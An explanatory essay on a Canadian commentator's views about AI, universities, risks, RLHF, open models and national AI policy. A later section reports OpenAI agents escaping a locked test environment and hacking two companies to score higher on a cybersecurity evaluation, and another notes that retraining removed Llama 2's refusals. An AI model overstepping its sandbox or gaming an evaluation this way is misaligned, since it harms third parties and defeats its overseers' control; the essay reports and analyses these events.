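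A degree lets employers and professional bodies make decisions without assessing each person from scratch. Daley thinks an AI could judge someone's competence but could not, at present, grant a credential that other institutions would honour. This protects universities most in fields such as medicine and engineering, where the law requires a qualification. Elsewhere, employers can drop the degree requirement whenever they find a cheaper test. Ithaka S+R's *Postsecondary Value in the Age of AI* finds that the evidence still supports the value of postsecondary education for individual students, though that value varies among them. A degree also loses value if employers suspect that a chatbot did the work, so employers can rely on degrees only if students learn.

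Jim Davies, a cognitive scientist at Carleton University, told University Affairs that generative AI could "make it so that students aren't learning anything". Daley agreed that banning it is sometimes appropriate, but thought it could also help with study and debate. A reader of Daley's 2026 essay objected that people still have to read, write and analyse a lot of text to think well, however fast AI finds answers. Another reader, who teaches ethics to MBA students, reported a tenfold jump in their critical insight after requiring them to use AI, but only once they had read the material.

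An experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2024) with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students supports both Davies and Daley. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without one, but then scored 17% worse than that group on an exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did not significantly harm exam scores. Daley had praised AI to Barss and Ferguson as a tutor with "infinite time and patience", but the tutor's design evidently matters a great deal. Western University's business school began reviewing professors' use of an AI tutor after students in one course complained about the chatbot's cost and reliability, according to CP24's *Western University business school reviewing use of AI tutor by professors* (2026).

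Daley takes forming judgement to include becoming someone who notices an ethical problem without being told to look for one. He thinks people become like that through seminars, clinical placements and years of supervised responsibility. He admits that this is "easier to invoke than to operationalize", and that universities have often made pious claims about character that came to little. A harder problem is that doctoral students form their judgement by doing research beside someone more experienced, and in his 2025 model AI does that research. A university that wanted to keep forming judgement this way would have to pay students to do work that AI could do better, much as schools still teach arithmetic.

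Convening means bringing government, industry and the public together on terms that are not purely commercial. This is hard for an AI to do. Think tanks and professional associations can do it too, but universities have the advantage of being seen as independent. That reputation is harder to maintain when they buy essential tools from the companies whose products they are discussing.

Accountability is the most original of the four. A professor who publishes risks their reputation and career, and Daley suggests that universities could become guarantors of expertise, vouching for claims they didn't produce. But companies can answer for AI too. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Universities seldom vouch for what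 their professors publish, because academic freedom leaves each author responsible. A guarantor must also be able to check the work. In a scenario where AI is better at research than any person, a professor's signature may mean little unless the university can repeat the experiment. The four functions might save the university as an institution, but it might still need far fewer researchers.

### The Ontario task force

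Daley was vice-chair of the Council of Ontario Universities' seven-member task force on AI, under Vivek Goel, the president of the University of Waterloo. The task force's May 2026 report is a collective document and is more cautious than Daley's essay. According to University Affairs' *Universities urged to work together to ramp up AI adoption*, the task force advised universities to plan for both gradual and rapid change, redesign assessments around judgement and critical thinking, give more weight to fieldwork and community engagement, and train students and staff in AI at several levels.

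The task force found that universities were still at an early stage with AI and that cost was a significant barrier, with small institutions most at risk of being left behind. It therefore recommended shared platforms and joint purchasing. According to OCAD University, whose interim head of IT services served on the task force, the task force also asked Ottawa to pay for secure Canadian computing infrastructure and support research talent, and asked Ontario to back joint purchasing and help AI products made in the province to grow.

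The task force also named loss of autonomy to dominant technology companies as a risk, and Daley's convening function depends on independence. Yet the Council of Ontario Universities' *Charting a Path Forward for Ontario Universities in the Age of AI* (2026), the statement that launched the report, includes endorsements from the heads of the AI company Cohere and the educational software company D2L. The endorsements show how closely universities now work with firms that may want to sell to them, though they aren't evidence that either company influenced the recommendations.

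After the report came out, Daley told Western University that "we have created machines that are recognizably intelligent" and that the university's roles as educator, cultural reservoir and place of discovery would be "more important than ever". He had been less sure in the essay, where he called the formation of judgement "a defensible bet" and supposed that machines would be better at discovery.

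## Which AI risks has he raised, and what would he do about them?

In his University Affairs essay, Daley imagines machines that do research better than anyone, but he doesn't ask whether people could control them. He had discussed that question two years earlier, when Barss and Ferguson raised "The Terminator Problem", the idea that people might lose control of AI and that it might one day control them. Daley said that killer robots were speculative "right now". He thought people should take the idea seriously and discuss it, but he called existential threats "only possibilities" and was more interested in immediate realities.

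The Logic describes a split among AI researchers and executives over worst-case warnings, with Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, among those who rejected them. Daley didn't reject the warnings, but he gave them a low priority. That was understandable in early 2024, when the best models could carry out tasks of only a few minutes by themselves. His stated reason was less convincing, because every danger is only a possibility until it happens. He later told universities that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late, and that argument applies even more strongly to an irreversible loss of control.

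Daley gave one example of a present benefit of AI and one of a present harm, and got a detail wrong in each. He credited DeepMind with a new class of antibiotics that could save tens of thousands of lives. The discovery that fits his description came from MIT, where Wong and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on test results for about 39,000 compounds, used them to screen 12 million more, and tested 283 of those in the laboratory. Two compounds from a new structural class worked against drug-resistant staph infections in mice. Nobody had given them to patients, so saving lives was still only a possibility.

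As an example of harm, Daley cited a fake Joe Biden telling people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. He described it as a YouTube video, but it was an automated phone call in a cloned voice, which reached thousands of voters two days before the January 2024 vote. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. The call is good evidence that a convincing fake is cheap to make, but it does little to support Daley's claim that deepfakes can disrupt elections.

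### Should people trust less?

In 2023, Daley described a different kind of deception to Western News. A language model can run many "sock puppet" accounts, posing as people who don't exist, to make a political position look more popular than it is. His remedy was to train people to be sceptical again and not to trust anything they can't verify for themselves. "The world was like that before," he said. In the alumni interview, he also proposed better detection tools and media literacy, and said people should doubt photographs and videos as they doubt written text.

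Nobody could follow the strict version of this advice. A voter can't personally verify the inflation rate or a count in another province, and has to rely on sources with a good record. General scepticism also makes people doubt true claims. Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that these reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. If someone sees 95 true reports and 5 fakes, and becomes ten percentage points less likely to believe each of them, that person will on average reject 9.5 more true reports and 0.5 more fakes.

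Politicians can exploit such doubt by dismissing a real recording as a fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". The AI North Brief, a Canadian podcast, suggests this may be more dangerous than the fakes. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans that calling a story misinformation helped politicians survive scandals reported in text, but not scandals caught on video. If people learned to doubt video as much as text, as Daley advises, this tactic might start working for video too. Teaching people to check who published a claim and what other sources report would avoid some of this damage.

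Evidence from Canada's 2025 federal election is mixed on how urgent the problem is. At the halfway point, CTV News (2025) reported that AI and manipulated images had played a smaller role than some had feared, though one expert warned that more might be circulating in private channels. Later in the campaign, McGill University's *Aengus Bridgman on the Rise of Deepfake Scams and Political Disinformation* (2025) described a dramatic surge in fake political content, including deepfake videos of Mark Carney. Many of these fakes promoted scams, so they could circulate in large numbers without changing many votes.

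### Whose values does a chatbot learn?

Daley's concern about values began with a question about bias. He told Western News that AI reflects the biases of the people who train it, much as children can reflect their parents' biases. He pointed to the method OpenAI used to stop ChatGPT from saying offensive things, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

People first write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the language model to imitate them. Then the model writes several answers to each new request, and people rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score $r$. It fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

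$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Finally, the language model practises on many requests while the reward model scores its answers. The training program adjusts the language model to maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model now gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability before this step. The second term penalises the model for moving far from where it started, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, models tend to end up giving strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

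Daley objected that ChatGPT therefore follows values set by "Silicon Valley tech professionals", which may not suit someone in a small village in sub-Saharan Africa. He was right about who sets the rules, though other people do much of the rating. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's close predecessor, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, and among those who answered a survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. But OpenAI wrote the contractors' instructions and favoured applicants whose judgements matched those of its own researchers. Durmus and colleagues (2023) later asked a language model questions from international opinion surveys, and its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

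The mathematics supports a stronger argument than the one Daley made. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The reward model then scores A higher by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points. If the language model initially gives both answers equally often, full training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the odds of A over B to $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, so the view held by 30% of raters almost disappears. Hiring raters from more countries would change which view wins but wouldn't preserve the others.

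### Open models

Daley's solution was to "democratize access to AI", so that any cultural group could build a model with its own values. He praised Meta for releasing models openly and said governments that wanted to lock the technology down were heading for "the worst possible outcome", in which only a handful of elites have a say. He called the idea of one company or country dominating the research "existentially dangerous", a few months before he described existential threats from machines as mere possibilities.

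He didn't explain how such dominance would endanger humanity, but *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues that large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subservience of whole societies. It also argues that openness makes AI safer because more people can find and counter threats, as in cyber-security. It favours regulating high-risk applications.

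A village can change an open-weight model's values, but a criminal can use the same procedure to remove its refusals. Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 retraining Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, which then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. A developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2023) argued in a blog post that the only way to prevent misuse of an open model is for it to lack the dangerous abilities.

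Supporters of openness can reply that keeping the weights secret doesn't stop all misuse, because criminals can also buy or steal access to closed models. And if closed models stay ahead of open ones, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before most attackers have equally good tools. Willison reports that even Anthropic, which warned that models could be "misused to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks", said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

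A head start helps most where a defender can install a fix. It would help much less against a new pathogen, since making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating software. Daley's case for openness was therefore strong for the chatbots of 2023, which gave an attacker little expertise, but it gets weaker as models improve. If anyone could download the researcher in his spring-2032 scenario, they could also retrain it to help build weapons. A company could instead keep a model on its own servers and let groups adjust it there, but the company could still withdraw the service, and Daley's worry about dominance would remain.

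### After the Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI, a closed company, disclosed the summer's most alarming incident: its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

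On 28 July staff of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first day's count of signers, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic also endorsed the letter, according to the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Notebookcheck explains that the signers thought AI might soon automate AI research and wanted the option of a coordinated slowdown that others could verify, though they weren't asking anyone to stop.

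Two days later Daley told CTV News that there should be "caution and hesitancy" to make sure the technology is properly governed, because incidents like the OpenAI hack can happen. He added that the same systems could help find cures for rare diseases that nobody otherwise has the capacity to study. He expected the signers to have trouble winning over Washington, because China could move ahead if the United States slowed down. He therefore wanted a global mechanism, similar to the one used to verify nuclear arms control, that would "verify what level of capability everyone has".

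Daley's emphasis had clearly changed. In 2024 he had answered a question about loss of control by turning to antibiotics and deepfakes, but now he began with the danger and came to medicine second. It's less clear that he thought a takeover more likely. He had always said that people should take the idea seriously, his "right now" left room for new evidence, and he gave no probability in either interview. The attack was a real but limited loss of control, since agents had acted outside the limits their developer set. Machines that control people would require much more, including agents that can resist being shut down. Pachocki was more explicit than Daley. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

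Daley's attitude to governance seems to have changed more. In 2023 he warned against regulation that locked AI down. An autumn 2024 summary of one of his newsletter posts, listed on Reletter, begins "Forget regulation. Forget 'responsible development.'", which may mean only that neither would arrive in time. By 2026 he was calling for a worldwide inspection system. This is compatible with his support for open models, which are the easiest kind to inspect because anyone can download and test them. But a slowdown would require governments to limit who can train the most powerful models, and governments could not take back open models that developers had already released.

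### What could inspectors count?

AI models are harder to inspect than missiles or uranium. A model is a file that fits on a few disks, and tests may miss some of its abilities because they depend on the tools and computing time that people give it. Inspectors could more easily count chips. The argument on Haggstrom's blog is for registering large data centres and any training run above a threshold such as $10^{26}$ operations, the figure in a 2023 American executive order. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of that year, manages about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, so a run of that size would be hard to hide because it would occupy roughly 29,000 of them for 100 days.

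A fixed threshold gets less useful as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for three years, developers could match the same model with about 1,300 of those chips in 100 days, and many more organisations could afford to do it secretly. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold, or test models directly as Daley suggests. They would also have to catch a cheat before it gained a decisive lead, which gets harder if AI speeds up AI research.

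### Canada's choices

Daley had been thinking about dependence on other countries before the attack. In his closing keynote at a workshop in Toronto on 11 May 2026, he defined AI sovereignty as "preserving optionality", or keeping choices open, at as many layers of the technology as possible, from chips to data. Ivey Business School's *Canada’s AI strategy will depend on sovereignty and smart partnerships* (2026) quotes him saying that Canada would have no such choice over chips in the next five years. He proposes that Canada build for itself only where control is essential, and form different coalitions for different problems.

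*Governing AI as a Question of Public Power* (Sahar, 2026) summarises Daley's test as whether Canadian actors will have more options than before when the next squeeze comes. One such squeeze came in 2026, when Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, according to Fortune (2026). A Canadian hospital that relied on one of them would have needed another supplier, or an open-weight model on its own machines. Daley's test applies the fear of dominance he expressed in 2023 to a national budget. He also warned against subsidies that leave little lasting value in Canada and against public infrastructure that strengthens private market power.

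He was most hopeful about international standards. AI companies need large markets, so Canada, Japan, Korea and the European Union could have considerable influence if they agreed on rules. He wanted more Canadian experts on the committees that write them. Such rules might work for products sold in those markets, but they would have less effect on a model that a company uses only internally, and OpenAI's agents did their damage during an internal test.

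On 4 June Ottawa released *AI for All*, a 50-page national strategy whose six pillars include protecting democracy and building sovereign infrastructure (DLA Piper, *Canada unveils national AI strategy*, 2026). The government promised new legislation over the next five years (Schmitz, *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming*, 2026). An earlier AI bill had failed to pass Parliament. A member of the task force that advised on the strategy had complained that only four of the task force's 30 members focused on safety (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?*, 2026).

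In CTV News' *How Ottawa plans to scale up Canada's place in the AI race*, Daley discussed the strategy and what Ottawa should do to improve trust in AI. Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* reports that most Canadians do not trust AI, and that the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost found it hard to see how the strategy's approach to regulation would reassure them. Daley's test of sovereignty doesn't address this distrust, because someone wrongly refused a benefit by an AI system gains little from knowing that the system runs on Canadian computers. At the May workshop, Jonathan Obar of York University proposed giving people a clear way to challenge such decisions, which would help them more directly.
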